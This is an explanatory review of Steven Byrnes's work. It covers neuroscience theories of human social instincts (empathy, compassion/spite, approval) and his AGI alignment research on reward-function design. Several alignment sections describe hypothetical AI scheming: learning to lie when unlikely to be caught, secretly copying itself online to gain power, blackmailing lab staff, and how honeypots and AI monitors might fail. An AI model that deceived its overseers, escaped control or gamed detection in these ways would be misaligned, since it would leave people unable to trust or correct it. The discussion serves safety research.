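This kind of learning can go wrong if the cortex is busy with something else. If you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when your brainstem detects a spider, a Thought Assessor that simply recorded whatever you were thinking about would learn to make you nervous about Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this in two ways. The brainstem forces your attention onto the spider, which pushes out the daydream. The Thought Assessor also learns only while you are paying attention to what you see. When you imagine or remember things, it still produces its output but doesn't update.

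Byrnes then applies the same two ideas to feelings. The cortex has patterns that stand for states of your own body, such as tension, pain or warmth. Normally these patterns have to match the signals coming from your body. Byrnes proposes that when a detector responds to a person, it draws your attention to that person and, for a fraction of a second, switches off your attention to those signals. The patterns then no longer have to match how you feel, so they settle into whatever fits your thoughts about the person. If the person looks tense, the pattern for tension becomes active.

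A Thought Assessor that has learned from your own body what tension is like then responds to the pattern. It doesn't learn during this moment, so its response isn't corrected in the way Byrnes describes in the tofu argument, even though the tension isn't yours. When the person signal is active at the same time, the Steering Subsystem interprets the Thought Assessor's output as a feeling that probably belongs to somebody else.

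Byrnes thinks the brain needs at least two Thought Assessors for the same bodily reaction. He gives the example of Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One Thought Assessor learns from what you see and makes you tense when Zoe walks towards you, because your conversations with her are usually stressful. The other learns from the cortex's patterns for feelings and responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. The Steering Subsystem can therefore receive both your reaction to Zoe and your impression of her feelings.

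It isn't clear that the second Thought Assessor would distinguish Zoe's feelings from the feelings you associate with her. Byrnes says that the simulation may be no more than an association, in which the idea of Zoe brings up the idea of stress. But if Zoe always makes you anxious, thinking about her could bring up the idea of anxiety even when she is calm. You aren't paying attention to your body at that moment, but you would still remember how she usually makes you feel. The mechanism needs some way to favour Zoe's feelings, because an association alone doesn't show whose feeling it is.

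The proposal also implies that innate social reactions can respond directly only to what another person feels, not to what they see or think. You can easily imagine Zoe looking at a saxophone, but your hypothalamus can't use that information because it has no concept of a saxophone, though it does have signals for pain, arousal and goosebumps.

### A friend in pain, then an enemy

Byrnes's main example of an instinct built from these parts is what he calls the "compassion / spite circuit". It adds an innate setting that runs from friend to enemy. On the friend side, you feel the other person is on your team. On the enemy side, you hate them, and at the extreme you want to attack them immediately.

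Suppose a friend shuts her fingers in a car door while you are standing nearby. On Byrnes's account, the following happens in your brain within about a second:

1. Your brainstem detects her cry and her face. The person signal switches on, and your eyes and attention turn to her.
2. Your attention to your own body switches off. Your cortex understands that she is hurt, so its pattern for pain becomes active even though your own fingers are fine.
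3. A Thought Assessor that learned from your own unpleasant experiences responds to that pattern, and signals displeasure to your Steering Subsystem.
4. Your Steering Subsystem receives the displeasure signal while the person signal is on. Together they mean that a person seems to be feeling bad.
5. Because the setting for her is "friend", the Steering Subsystem issues a penalty. The thought of her pain is unpleasant to you, and you want it to stop.

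Now suppose the fingers belong to somebody you hate. The first four steps are the same, and your brain registers that person's pain as it did your friend's. But the setting is "enemy", so in the fifth step the Steering Subsystem issues a reward. You feel schadenfreude, and you might have been tempted to slam the door yourself if you'd had the chance.

Byrnes adds that the reaction should depend on how important the person is to you. You may feel equally friendly towards your neighbour and your boss, but you will probably react more strongly to your boss's feelings. He uses physiological arousal, the jolt of alertness you get when you recognise somebody important, to make the reward or penalty larger. Roughly, then:

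reward = *s* × *a* × *p*

Here *s* is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, *a* is your arousal, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems, which is negative if they seem displeased. When someone is in pain, *p* is negative, so the product *s* × *a* × *p* is a penalty if they are a friend and a reward if they are an enemy. When someone is happy, the signs reverse, so a friend's good news is rewarding and an enemy's is painful.

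This result complicates any attempt to borrow from human instincts when designing an AGI. In 2022 Byrnes hoped that developers could keep the good instincts and remove the bad ones. But if his circuit is right, compassion and spite use almost entirely the same machinery, and one setting separates them. Developers could perhaps fix that setting permanently at "friend", but they would first need to know what it does elsewhere in the brain and how people come to have friends and enemies.

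### How the same circuit produces a desire for approval

Byrnes started the year looking for the mechanism behind the drive to feel liked or admired. To his surprise, he concluded that the compassion circuit already explains it.

The circuit makes you want a friend to feel good. Byrnes argues that, because of when it is most active, it can also make you want a friend to feel good about you, without another circuit to tell what the friend is thinking about. Eye contact is one of the strongest triggers for the person signal, and somebody making eye contact with you is almost certainly thinking about you. So is somebody who turns to face you, or who walks up and says "hey". The circuit is therefore most active when the other person's feelings are likely to be about you. Over many such moments, you learn to want people to be pleased when they think of you.

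If one circuit causes both drives, people with a lot of compassion should also care a lot about approval, but Byrnes's impression is that the two vary somewhat independently. He suggests that the balance between them depends on what usually triggers the circuit. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision or to distant voices, but reliably reacts when somebody looks at or speaks to her. Her circuit is active mostly when other people are thinking about her, so her desire for approval will be stronger than her compassion.

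He thinks many autistic people have the opposite pattern. They react strongly to a glimpse of a person or a distant voice, but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. Their compassion would then develop fairly typically, while their desire for approval would be unusually weak.

These explanations fit what Byrnes wanted to explain, but he devised them to do that, so a confirmed new prediction would be better evidence. In a footnote, he predicts that people with naturally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion. But he says that he didn't check this, and that other factors could easily hide the effect.

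The circuit also changed Byrnes's view of whose approval people want. His June 2024 recipe said people wanted approval from those they admired, but in the sketch they want it from anyone whose reactions feel important to them, whether or not they admire that person much. For example, Byrnes's nine-year-old was desperate to impress his parents but barely cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

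He briefly proposes a similar circuit for a drive to feel feared, which would explain why some people seek dominance. It responds to another person's fear or submission, whereas the first circuit responds to their pleasure. The circuit as he drew it has a flaw. If a bully threatens you and your friend, and your friend gives in, your brain might reward you for your friend's submission. Byrnes suggests fixing this by switching the circuit off whenever you are afraid yourself. In 2025 he reorganised these drives into four separately named rewards.

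### Published neuroscience and conjecture

Byrnes says his confidence falls as the proposal goes on. He considers the background, the innate detectors and the Thought Assessors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the use of attention and the reading of other people's feelings, and calls the specific instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The first of those ratings is too high, because the background includes the disputed claim that the cortex learns from scratch. The case for innate detectors is much stronger. Nearly all animals treat their own species differently from other things when they mate, fight or care for their young, so they must have some way of recognising it.

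Published research also supports some other components. The superior colliculus does crude visual processing, although Byrnes isn't certain that all the relevant detectors are there. The locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the human brain, controls arousal, and its activity can rise and fall within half a second, which is fast enough for the role he gives it. He models the friend-or-enemy setting as two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, based on how the hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness.

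But showing that the components exist doesn't show that the brain connects them as Byrnes proposes. Nobody has identified the person signal, the signal that switches off attention to one's own body, or the friend-or-enemy setting. Byrnes guesses that the person signal is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, because cells there are often involved in social behaviour. He mentions acetylcholine and serotonin as possibilities for the signal that switches off attention, but has no strong opinion. He thinks the Thought Assessor that picks up other people's feelings is somewhere in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex.

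Animal experiments provide limited support. Rats in one experiment chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and rats in another freed trapped rats, but only when they felt friendly towards them. The compassion circuit would predict this, but Byrnes points out that a simpler rule could explain it too. If rats squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats find the sound rewarding, those other rats could learn to help without simulating anyone's feelings. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to hurt rats they hate, which the spite half of the circuit would predict if rats have it.

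The theory itself also has gaps. The biggest is that Byrnes doesn't explain how the brain decides who is a friend. He suggests that liking somebody, perhaps because they gave you food, moves the setting towards "friend", but he expects many other circuits to affect it. He treats arousal as a single quantity, which he knows is probably too simple. His account of submission is only a starting point, and he expects there are many other social instincts he hasn't described.

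Some of these gaps may be impossible to fill from existing research. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells, each with its own role, and Byrnes notes in the 2024 review that nobody has measured most of them. He could read every relevant paper and still not find the friend-or-enemy setting, just as he failed to find the cells that control laughter.

He suggests that researchers could look for the person signal by starting with one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, finding out which groups of cells it sends signals to, and studying those groups one by one. This proposal and the one for laughter begin the last of his four steps, finding decisive experiments. But the person signal is only one part of the circuit, and finding it would not show that the brain uses it to produce compassion.

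Byrnes also hopes that connectomics, which maps the wiring of whole brains, will help. In the sketch he guessed that a complete map of a mouse's brain was years rather than decades away, and that with enough funding a human one might be ready well before AGI. Such a map would show which of the hundreds of cell groups connect to each other, but researchers would still have to work out what each group's signals mean, including which ones stand for "friend" or "enemy".

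### The preprint and the verdict on the year

Byrnes later posted the sketch as a preprint on Zenodo, an online research repository. The third version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is dated 27 May 2026 and has 26 pages and 21 figures. Its Zenodo entry doesn't list any changes from earlier versions. The abstract addresses the same question as the 2024 post and gives the same outline of an answer, but it emphasises the components with the most support, such as visual processing in the superior colliculus and learning in the amygdala, and leaves out the friend-or-enemy setting.

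In December 2024, Byrnes called the year "a banner year". He considered the first of his two problems solved, because he could now propose several specific instincts based on transient empathetic simulation. For the second, he had a possible explanation of how the brain implements them, but he said many details were hazy.

The answer was incomplete by the standard Byrnes had set himself. The sketch accounts fairly well for everyday behaviour and evolution, but offers mostly guesses about where to look for the neurons. It was still an advance on 2022, because other people now had a specific circuit to criticise.

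In the 2024 review, Byrnes put the neuroscience on hold without first testing his proposed answer. He wanted to return to the larger problem of making AGI safe, which he had neglected while he was "so deep in neuroscience". Now that he thought he understood social instincts in outline, he planned to spend 2025 working out what reward function a brain-like AGI should have, how developers should train and test it, and what they should do with it afterwards. He also planned some teaching and outreach, possibly including a journal paper. He expected to go back to social instincts eventually, but only after deciding what he still needed to learn about them for AGI safety.

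## 2025: which reward functions avoid a ruthless AI?

Byrnes's 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, sorts his activities into eight "thrusts", two of which deal with what reward function an AGI should have. In Thrust B, he tried to understand how any reward function could produce an AI that isn't a ruthless optimizer, meaning an agent that treats people and norms only as means or obstacles to its goal. In Thrust C, he kept developing his theory of human social drives. He is proudest of his conceptual progress in Thrust B.

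In *Self-dialogue* (February 2025), Byrnes wrote that he had long been confused about whether a brain-like AGI would scheme if its programmers used the usual kinds of reward. Sceptical questions from a commenter, Sharmake Farah, had prompted him to write out a debate with himself. In July he published a version one-fifth as long, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, whose title states his conclusion.

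### A penalty for getting caught

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the outside world, not on what the agent is thinking. He took the name from behaviourism, a school of psychology that studied behaviour and, in what he admits is a caricature, refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. Nearly every reward function in AI research fits the definition. A program learning a video game gets a reward when its score goes up. Chatbot developers often train a second model on examples of good and bad answers, then reward the chatbot according to how that model scores its answers.

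Byrnes describes an AI as scheming if it pretends to be cooperative while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do something terrible, even if it never finds one.

Suppose a company trains an AI to run experiments and report the results honestly. Byrnes's argument would then go like this:

1. The programmers penalise the AI for lying. But they can penalise only the lies they detect, so the penalty is really for getting caught.
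2. They can't detect every lie. Some will be borderline, such as failing to mention a run that went badly.
3. "Don't lie" therefore fits the AI's rewards most of the time, while "don't lie unless nobody will notice" fits them all the time.
4. A capable learner will pick up the rule that fits better, even if it is more complicated. MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.
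5. The AI comes to like breaking rules undetected, and this liking spreads from small omissions to much worse things.

Some invented numbers make the third step clearer. Suppose an honest report of a failed experiment earns nothing, while a false claim of success earns 10 points if the programmers believe it and loses 50 if they don't. If they detect nine out of ten clumsy lies, a clumsy lie loses the AI 44 points on average, and it will soon stop telling them. If they detect only one subtle lie in twenty, a subtle lie earns it 7 points on average. Lying earns more than honesty whenever the chance of detection is below one in six. Raising the penalty to 990 points would make the AI more careful but not honest, because lying would still earn more when the chance of detection was below one in a hundred.

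In the outcome Byrnes fears, the AI would want to secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power by any means available. Almost any goal would give the AI a reason to do this, because the copy would be a "friend on the outside". If the AI wants to write a great scientific paper, the copy could hire ghostwriters and buy computing power. If it only wants to maximize its reward signal, the copy could blackmail the laboratory's staff.

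Byrnes concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning doesn't always find the most rewarding strategy. He therefore spends most of the post on eight reasons why an AI might not end up ruthless.

### Whether overseers have to be perfect

Developers could set honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and penalise the AI for taking them, in the hope that it would stop wanting to misbehave. Byrnes argues that this would teach the AI which misbehaviour gets punished without changing what it wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner whose guards have caught him escaping a few times and punished him harshly. The prisoner has learned which escapes fail, but he still wants to escape. Byrnes finds it absurd to think that, if a riot left the guards dead and the front door open, this man would sit in the empty prison and wait for the police to lock him up again.

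But the prisoner wanted to be free before anybody punished him. An AI starts its training without that desire, so the analogy doesn't rule out honeypots stopping the desire from forming. To rule that out, Byrnes has to rely on his claim that nobody can catch everything. He still recommends honeypots as a way to check whether some other plan has worked.

Byrnes had argued that developers couldn't solve the problem by having AI assistants monitor the AI in training, because the assistants wouldn't be perfect. One commenter replied that the assistants only need to be good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit them, which is a high bar but much lower than perfection. The commenter said developers could begin with a human overseer who isn't scheming, and use each aligned assistant to help oversee the next AI. The commenter also told Byrnes to "pick an assumption and stick with it", because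 they thought he was treating the hostile AI as magically capable and every helpful AI as flawed.

Byrnes accepted part of this and rewrote the passage. He granted that assistants might keep an AI from sliding very far from small deceptions into large ones, but said his claim was only about what the AI would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it. He compared the AI to a small child who gets a thrill from climbing trees and sincerely says he wants to go to outer space. It is easy to stop the child from commandeering a rocket, but to stop him from wanting to go, you would have to follow him around and keep him from ever climbing anything. Byrnes expects an AI to get its first thrills from trivial violations that nobody notices.

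Which view is right depends on whether the AI can tell in advance which violations will go unnoticed. If it can't, it has no exception to learn, and in the example above it does best by never lying as long as its overseers catch more than one lie in six. If it can, it will learn to tell the lies they would miss, even if they catch most lies. Byrnes has good reason to think that a very capable planner could learn the difference, but its overseers would be getting more capable too. His argument is enough to treat scheming as a serious danger, but not to justify his statement that behaviourist reward functions are all "doomed" to produce it.

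Another objection in the comments was that training rewards an AI only for what its actions achieve within some limited time, so slower schemes would never be rewarded. Byrnes answered that an agent that can plan isn't limited in this way. He gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan.

### The argument in 2026

Byrnes has since restated the argument for people who find it odd to expect ruthlessness from an AI. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) is a dialogue between him and a fictional optimist about artificial superintelligence, or ASI. He begins by arguing that an AI that can build an innovative company over several years isn't choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work.

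Byrnes thinks only imitation and consequentialism can explain an AI's abilities in practice. He believes imitation of people accounts for almost everything today's language models can do. An AI that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. By consequentialism he means wanting the future to turn out a certain way and searching for actions that will bring it about. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed to do this by any means available. He expects an ASI to need consequentialism, since imitation can't take it far beyond what people already know.

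Byrnes calls these algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". If the programmers decide that it's good for the human to be happy, the algorithm searches for whatever is most likely to make the human happy, which could mean drugging them by force. He now treats the lesson about lying as another example of this problem.

In a 2026 list of questions and answers, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he supports this with results from existing programs. A computer runs the reward function as written, even if the programmer meant something else. A graduate student once used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program won by default by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. This is good evidence that such programs exploit their programmers' oversights, but weaker evidence that an AGI would turn on people,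 because that depends on how the AGI's goals would generalise outside the game.

Byrnes agrees with researchers who object that trained agents don't literally maximise their reward functions, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He calls an agent a ruthless sociopath if it doesn't care whether people live or die, which can be true even of an agent whose goals are muddled. He says an AGI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as bad for us as one that wanted only paperclips.

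Others suggest that kindness will win out through competition, as it may have done in human evolution. Byrnes replies that somebody has to build a kind AGI before it can compete. Evolution produced the human reward function by trying out an enormous number of variations. Using a 2020 estimate by Cotra, Byrnes calculates that this took roughly a quadrillion times as much computation as training GPT-5 would. Programmers can't run a search that large, so they have to write most of the reward function themselves.

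Byrnes is still fairly hopeful that a solution exists. He calls the approach "terrifying" rather than "guaranteed-fatal" because he believes human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, and people aren't ruthless all the time.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

*Reward Function Design* (December 2025) explains the human exception with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being called Omega offers you a button. If you press it, Omega will destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens, so far away that you could never see or hear them, and your spouse will get a small bubble tea. Nobody will ever know. Byrnes would refuse, but he says an AI with a behaviourist reward function would gradually learn to accept offers like this, because nothing bad happens to it when nobody finds out.

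The difference is that if you pressed the button, you would feel a displeasure as real as a stubbed toe whenever you thought about the aliens. Byrnes classifies compassion as non-behaviourist because the reward or penalty depends on what you are thinking. Thought alone can also produce a reward. If somebody important said something confusing to you an hour ago and you now realise it was a compliment, you feel good now.

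Byrnes regards the Thought Assessors, which give the innate circuits this information, as a crude form of interpretability built into the brain's reward function.

Thought Assessors also make the penalty last. If your innate circuits penalised only the sight of a spider, you could close your eyes and feel better. Any nervousness that carried over to unseen spiders would soon fade, just as a child learns that feta isn't tofu. Byrnes describes this carry-over as generalisation "downstream" of the reward signals. A Thought Assessor adds generalisation "upstream" of them. It responds to the idea that a spider is nearby by triggering a real penalty, so you keep avoiding the spider.

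A reward that depends on thoughts isn't automatically safe. Curiosity is one such reward, and Byrnes thinks giving it to an AI makes alignment harder. A commenter on the scheming post pointed out that an AI might learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity its programmers rewarded, just as it might learn to fool an outside observer. Byrnes partly agreed. He had already said the post was unsatisfying mainly because it didn't explain exactly how his pessimistic argument fails for human-like rewards.

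### Four rewards from one circuit

Late in 2025, Byrnes published two posts on the human drives that he thinks keep people from being ruthless. He had completely rewritten them after a colleague caught a mistake. In *Social drives 1*, he divides the rewards from his 2024 compassion / spite circuit into four kinds. The kind depends on whether the other person seems like a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about you. "Friend" here includes people you look up to.

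| Reward | Trigger | Sign | Everyday consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend's feelings | Positive if the friend seems happy, negative if the friend seems to be suffering | You want to cheer up a friend who is miserable |
| Approval Reward | A friend's feelings while thinking about you | Positive if the friend is pleased with you, negative if not | You want credit for helping and hate to be blamed |
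| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy's feelings | Negative if the enemy seems happy, positive if the enemy seems to be suffering | You enjoy hearing that a rival has failed |
| Provocation Reward | An enemy's feelings while thinking about you | Negative if the enemy is pleased, positive if the enemy is upset | You want to pick a fight |

Byrnes gives Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward only a sentence each, because he considers them less important for AI alignment. Their signs in the table follow from his circuit, which reverses its output for enemies.

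The obvious benefit of Sympathy Reward is that it makes people want to relieve suffering. Byrnes thinks it also underlies a lot of moral reasoning. When people consider a principle such as preventing suffering in every sentient being, some thoughts feel appealing and others don't, and he attributes much of that difference to Sympathy Reward.

But if a friend's suffering makes you feel bad, you can also escape the penalty by thinking about something else, or by persuading yourself that your friend is fine or doesn't matter much. You can start to see the sufferer as an enemy, or stop seeing them as a person at all, which is how Byrnes explains dehumanization. He is puzzled that people don't do this every time. Part of his answer is that they like to imagine others admiring their compassion, which comes from Approval Reward.

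This is a human version of the loophole in behaviourist rewards. A person who is penalised only when thinking about suffering has a reason not to think about it, just as an AI that is penalised only when caught has a reason to hide what it does. If the reward depends on thoughts, hiding an action no longer avoids the penalty, but avoiding the thoughts that trigger it does.

Sympathy Reward can also err in the other direction, when people try to help something that has no welfare. Byrnes's example is Blake Lemoine, who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA. Even when the sufferer is real, sympathy by itself would lead people to help in alarming ways, such as slipping antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents this, because people also care what their friend would think of them.

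Byrnes also uses Sympathy Reward to explain why people blame those who get involved in a problem without solving it, and ignore those who do nothing. If Alice is abroad while Bob is suffering, onlookers can't tell how she feels from her failure to help. But if she deals with him in a relaxed, businesslike way and then leaves, they can tell that his suffering didn't bother her. He suggests that people learn from preschool on to value friends who drop everything to help, so they judge Alice as if she were an enemy.

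### From approval to norms and pride

Byrnes considers Approval Reward more important, and treats it as one of the keys to human morality and institutions. He explains the idea in *Social drives 2* (November 2025) and reprints the part about pride in *Reward Function Design*.

Suppose your friends like baggy jeans. When they see you in a pair, they are pleased with you, and you get Approval Reward. You can also get a weaker form of it at any moment by imagining how they would react if they saw you now. Byrnes thinks that people get into the habit of doing this, and that somebody with a typical brain might do it 10,000 times a day without noticing. He says the resulting feeling is sometimes called pride.

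Byrnes explains norm-following by the same process. For example, you keep wearing baggy jeans when your friends aren't there because you feel proud in them. If you see a stranger in skinny jeans, you may mock him and feel proud of that too, since your friends would approve. You can then tell them and enjoy their actual approval.

A commenter on *Social drives 2* objected that this explains how a norm persists better than how it starts. People might begin punishing harmful behaviour because they sympathise with the victims, but skinny jeans don't harm anyone. Byrnes called this good pushback and proposed that the social dynamics might first arise from non-social causes.

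Another difficulty is that people say they feel guilty about things they are sure nobody will discover, which is hard to explain if guilt comes from imagining somebody else's disapproval. In the comments on *Social drives 1*, Byrnes answered that you can consciously believe nobody will find out and still have a bit of the gut reaction to being found out. This explanation is plausible, but it would be hard to prove wrong.

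Approval Reward can make you want to impress a friend tomorrow, and you might plan ahead or lie to do it. Byrnes thinks consequentialist desires like this one make an AI ruthless. But pride is about what you are doing and thinking now. If you are proud of being honest, lying feels bad while you are doing it, even if it would get you something you want. Byrnes therefore thinks pride doesn't directly lead to the scheming that worries him.

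Byrnes notes that some people take pride in their compassion and others in their viciousness. Whether Approval Reward makes somebody decent depends largely on whose approval they want.

### The evidence for the four rewards

Byrnes supports this mainly with everyday experience. He also relies on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, where the circuit is mostly conjecture. He finds it elegant that one circuit could explain compassion, blame-avoidance and norm-following, but he says in a footnote to *Social drives 1* that there was no particular reason to expect this, and that there could equally well have been two, three or seven circuits.

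A commenter on that post asked about cases that don't seem to fit, such as admiring an enemy or feeling compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes suggested that the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two as your attention shifts. If you say that Genghis Khan's killings were catastrophic but he was a talented leader, you may see him as an enemy in the first half of the sentence and a friend in the second. That could be right, but if the setting can change so quickly, the theory can accommodate almost any mixture of feelings.

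The commenter had a similar worry, that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to his model as he went along, and proposed some experiments. In one, researchers would ask people to alternate quickly between thinking of admirable and blameworthy things about the same person, and measure activity in their cheek and brow muscles. If people can't feel both ways at once, the two sets of muscles should activate alternately.

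With few exceptions, Byrnes doubted that psychology experiments of this kind would be worth the time. He thought he could easily explain either result. For example, the two expressions might appear together because the feelings alternate too fast to separate. He said he was "acutely aware" of the risk of making up stories after the fact, and described much of what he had written in the thread as low-confidence brainstorming. He added that an experiment is useful when it can favour one plausible hypothesis over another, but he almost never has two and struggles to find even one that fits everything he knows.

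His footnote suggests a second hypothesis, though. If one circuit produces both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, damaging it should weaken both, but if each has its own circuit, damage to one might not affect the other. Researchers could test this only by working on the brain directly, probably in rodents, and only if rodents have something like Approval Reward. Byrnes himself wrote in December 2025 that his theory required "connectomic and other experimental data to ground the armchair hypothesizing".

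### A call for a new field

That admission comes from *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, which Byrnes adapted from a five-minute talk. He starts with how much a tiny edit to a reward function can change what an AI learns to do. AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If those two numbers were swapped, it would become superb at losing.

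Byrnes says that a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, an imbalance he also noted in 2022. He criticises proposals by Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins, and David Silver and Richard Sutton as cursory and flawed, but credits them for making proposals at all. If no safe reward function exists, he would like to know that too.

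A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy asked how the field related to existing work such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Byrnes answered that the field should have room for many ideas, including inverse reinforcement learning.

Another commenter, on the companion post *Reward Function Design*, suggested searching for good reward functions in simulations. Byrnes replied that researchers first need a theory good enough to give them a set of candidates, at least some of which would produce a good AGI. Trial and error could then help them adjust details such as the strength of each drive. Even then, an AI that behaved well in the simulation might feel compassion for other AIs but not for people.

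The companion post, subtitled "a starter pack", offers five ways of thinking about the problem. Three are distinctions between behaviourist and non-behaviourist rewards, between upstream and downstream generalisation, and between consequentialist and other desires. Byrnes illustrates the last with an AI that wants humans to remain in control. An AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could seize power now and hand it back later.

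A fourth is the distinction between outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment is when the programmers reward behaviour they didn't want, as in the tic-tac-toe example. Inner misalignment is when the AI's learned sense of what is good departs from the reward function in a situation it hasn't met before. For example, many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their innate drives would reward them for taking it. That is sensible for the person, but a programmer who had written those drives would have failed to predict what the person would want. Byrnes points out that this distinction assumes behaviourist rewards and becomes less useful when an AI gets rewards for its thoughts.

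The last question is how closely training should fit an AI's desires to its reward function. Byrnes calls it over-sculpting when the fit is so close that the AI exploits every mistake in the reward. Under-sculpting stops short of that, but leaves the AI's desires less predictable. Human compassion is partly under-sculpted, because the brain stops updating its model of other people's feelings when those people are absent.

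The starter pack contains no reward function that Byrnes would recommend. He hasn't found the general principle that makes human social instincts work, or shown that it would carry over to an AGI. He says the five ideas describe different parts of the same thing, but that he doesn't yet know how to combine them.

Between *Social drives 2* and the starter pack, Byrnes published *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. In *My AGI safety research*, he groups it with the two posts on social drives as part of an attempt to work out what would happen if somebody built an AGI with something like human social instincts. His answer in December 2025 was "Sorry, I don't know yet!", but he hoped he was finally equipped to take on the question in 2026.

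## The 2025 verdict on two ways to align an AI

Byrnes turned from neuroscience to alignment in 2025 because he felt that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns. The new work went slowly. In *My AGI safety research*, his 2025 review, he compares his 2024 research to zipping down a street and his 2025 research to wading through waist-deep mud. To stay motivated, he kept a list of things he thought he had learned since 2024. The list got quite long, but he was still in the mud at the end of the year, though in a different part of it.

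He finds neuroscience easier than alignment partly because other people have run many experiments on brains, and he can check his ideas against them. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so there is little comparable evidence about how to align one. Questions in neuroscience also have answers. People feel compassion, so something in the brain must produce it, but there may be no technique that makes a brain-like AGI safe. Finally, when something about the brain confuses him, he can usually reason from the many related things he thinks he understands. In alignment, he has few such starting points so far.

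Byrnes knows that a circuit behind compassion exists, so he should keep looking if he can't find it. He has no guarantee that there is a way to align an AGI, which makes it especially hard to know when to stop looking for one.

Byrnes began the year with bigger-picture thinking, as he had planned in the 2024 review. He wanted to know why so many alignment researchers were more optimistic than he was, some of whom gave humanity at least a 50% chance of surviving superintelligence. He published two posts about these disagreements and gave up on a third, about worlds with many AGIs. He spent much of the rest of the year on Plan Types 1 and 2.

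### How to plant a desire

Plan Type 1 is to act directly on what an AI wants. Byrnes described one way to do this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). He didn't know whether it would lead to a good future, but it was the least bad plan he had. He wrote that it was more or less what he would suggest trying if somebody published an algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow.

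He introduces it with the moon. Imagine that the person you admire most tells you the moon is awesome, at an age when you are very impressionable, and that you come away loving it. You might start collecting moon-themed trading cards or dream of going there. On Byrnes's account, your brain has changed the valence of one concept, meaning how motivating or aversive it is. As a simple model, he suggests that the valence of a whole thought is a weighted average of the valences of its parts:

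*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + …

The parts of a thought about hanging up a poster of the moon might be the moon, a poster on a wall, and a white circle on a black background. Each *v* is the valence of one part, and each *w* depends on how you are thinking, for example on which part has your attention. Raising *v* for the moon makes every thought that includes the moon more appealing. The thought of a villain blowing up the moon becomes unpleasant, because the moon is there and then it isn't.

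With an AGI, the programmers would make the change themselves:

1. They train the AGI until it has learned enough from human language to have a concept of "human flourishing".
2. They look for the pattern that represents this concept, perhaps by recording what is active when somebody in a video says the words.
3. They use interpretability to check that the pattern represents flourishing itself, and not somebody saying "human flourishing" in a video.
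4. They give the pattern an extremely high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero.
5. They let useful habits regain some valence, since an AGI that sees no value in recharging its battery may forget to do it.

If they set every other term in the formula to zero, a plan appeals to the AGI only to the extent that it activates "human flourishing".

The AGI must understand the concept before it is able and willing to hide its thoughts or copy itself, and Byrnes only hopes that it will. Choosing the concept is also difficult. "I am being helpful" would be hard to plant because, to find the right pattern, the programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and an AGI that was only pretending might behave the same way.

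Byrnes dismisses the worry that the AGI might trick itself into believing that people are already flourishing. He argues that somebody who loves the moon wouldn't choose to be brainwashed into thinking the moon is a paper circle on the ceiling, because the plan would sound terrible to them. A commenter replied that people fool themselves this way all the time, for example by avoiding every argument and calling the result harmony. Byrnes agreed that people can misjudge whether they are getting what they want, and that his AGI could too. His argument therefore rules out deliberate self-deception, but not mistakes about what flourishing looks like.

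### When the concept stops fitting

Byrnes expects an AGI to keep learning for as long as it runs, because otherwise it couldn't do anything important. This is a problem for Plan Type 1, since a concept like "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that change as the AGI learns more about the world. The AGI will also eventually have to apply the concept to situations unlike any it has met, which Byrnes and others call concept extrapolation.

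In 2023, a question in his own list of questions and answers was whether an AGI devoted to human flourishing would stop people from turning themselves into "transhumans", who would be better off but no longer quite human. He thought it might. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the AGI's concept contains only two associations, feeling well and having a human body. A typical person today scores 0.5 for feeling well and 1 for having a body. Then somebody invents a way to move a mind into a computer, where people score 1 for feeling well and 0 for having a body. How well each life matches the concept depends on how much weight each association has:

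| | Feeling well 60%, body 40% | Feeling well 70%, body 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Typical life today | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Life in a computer | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The first set of weights would make the AGI try to keep everybody in their bodies, and the second would make it try to move everybody into computers, whether or not people wanted that. Before the invention, both versions would have led to the same decision in every case, because everybody had a body and cases differed only in whether people felt well. The programmers could have watched the AGI make good decisions for years without learning which version they had planted.

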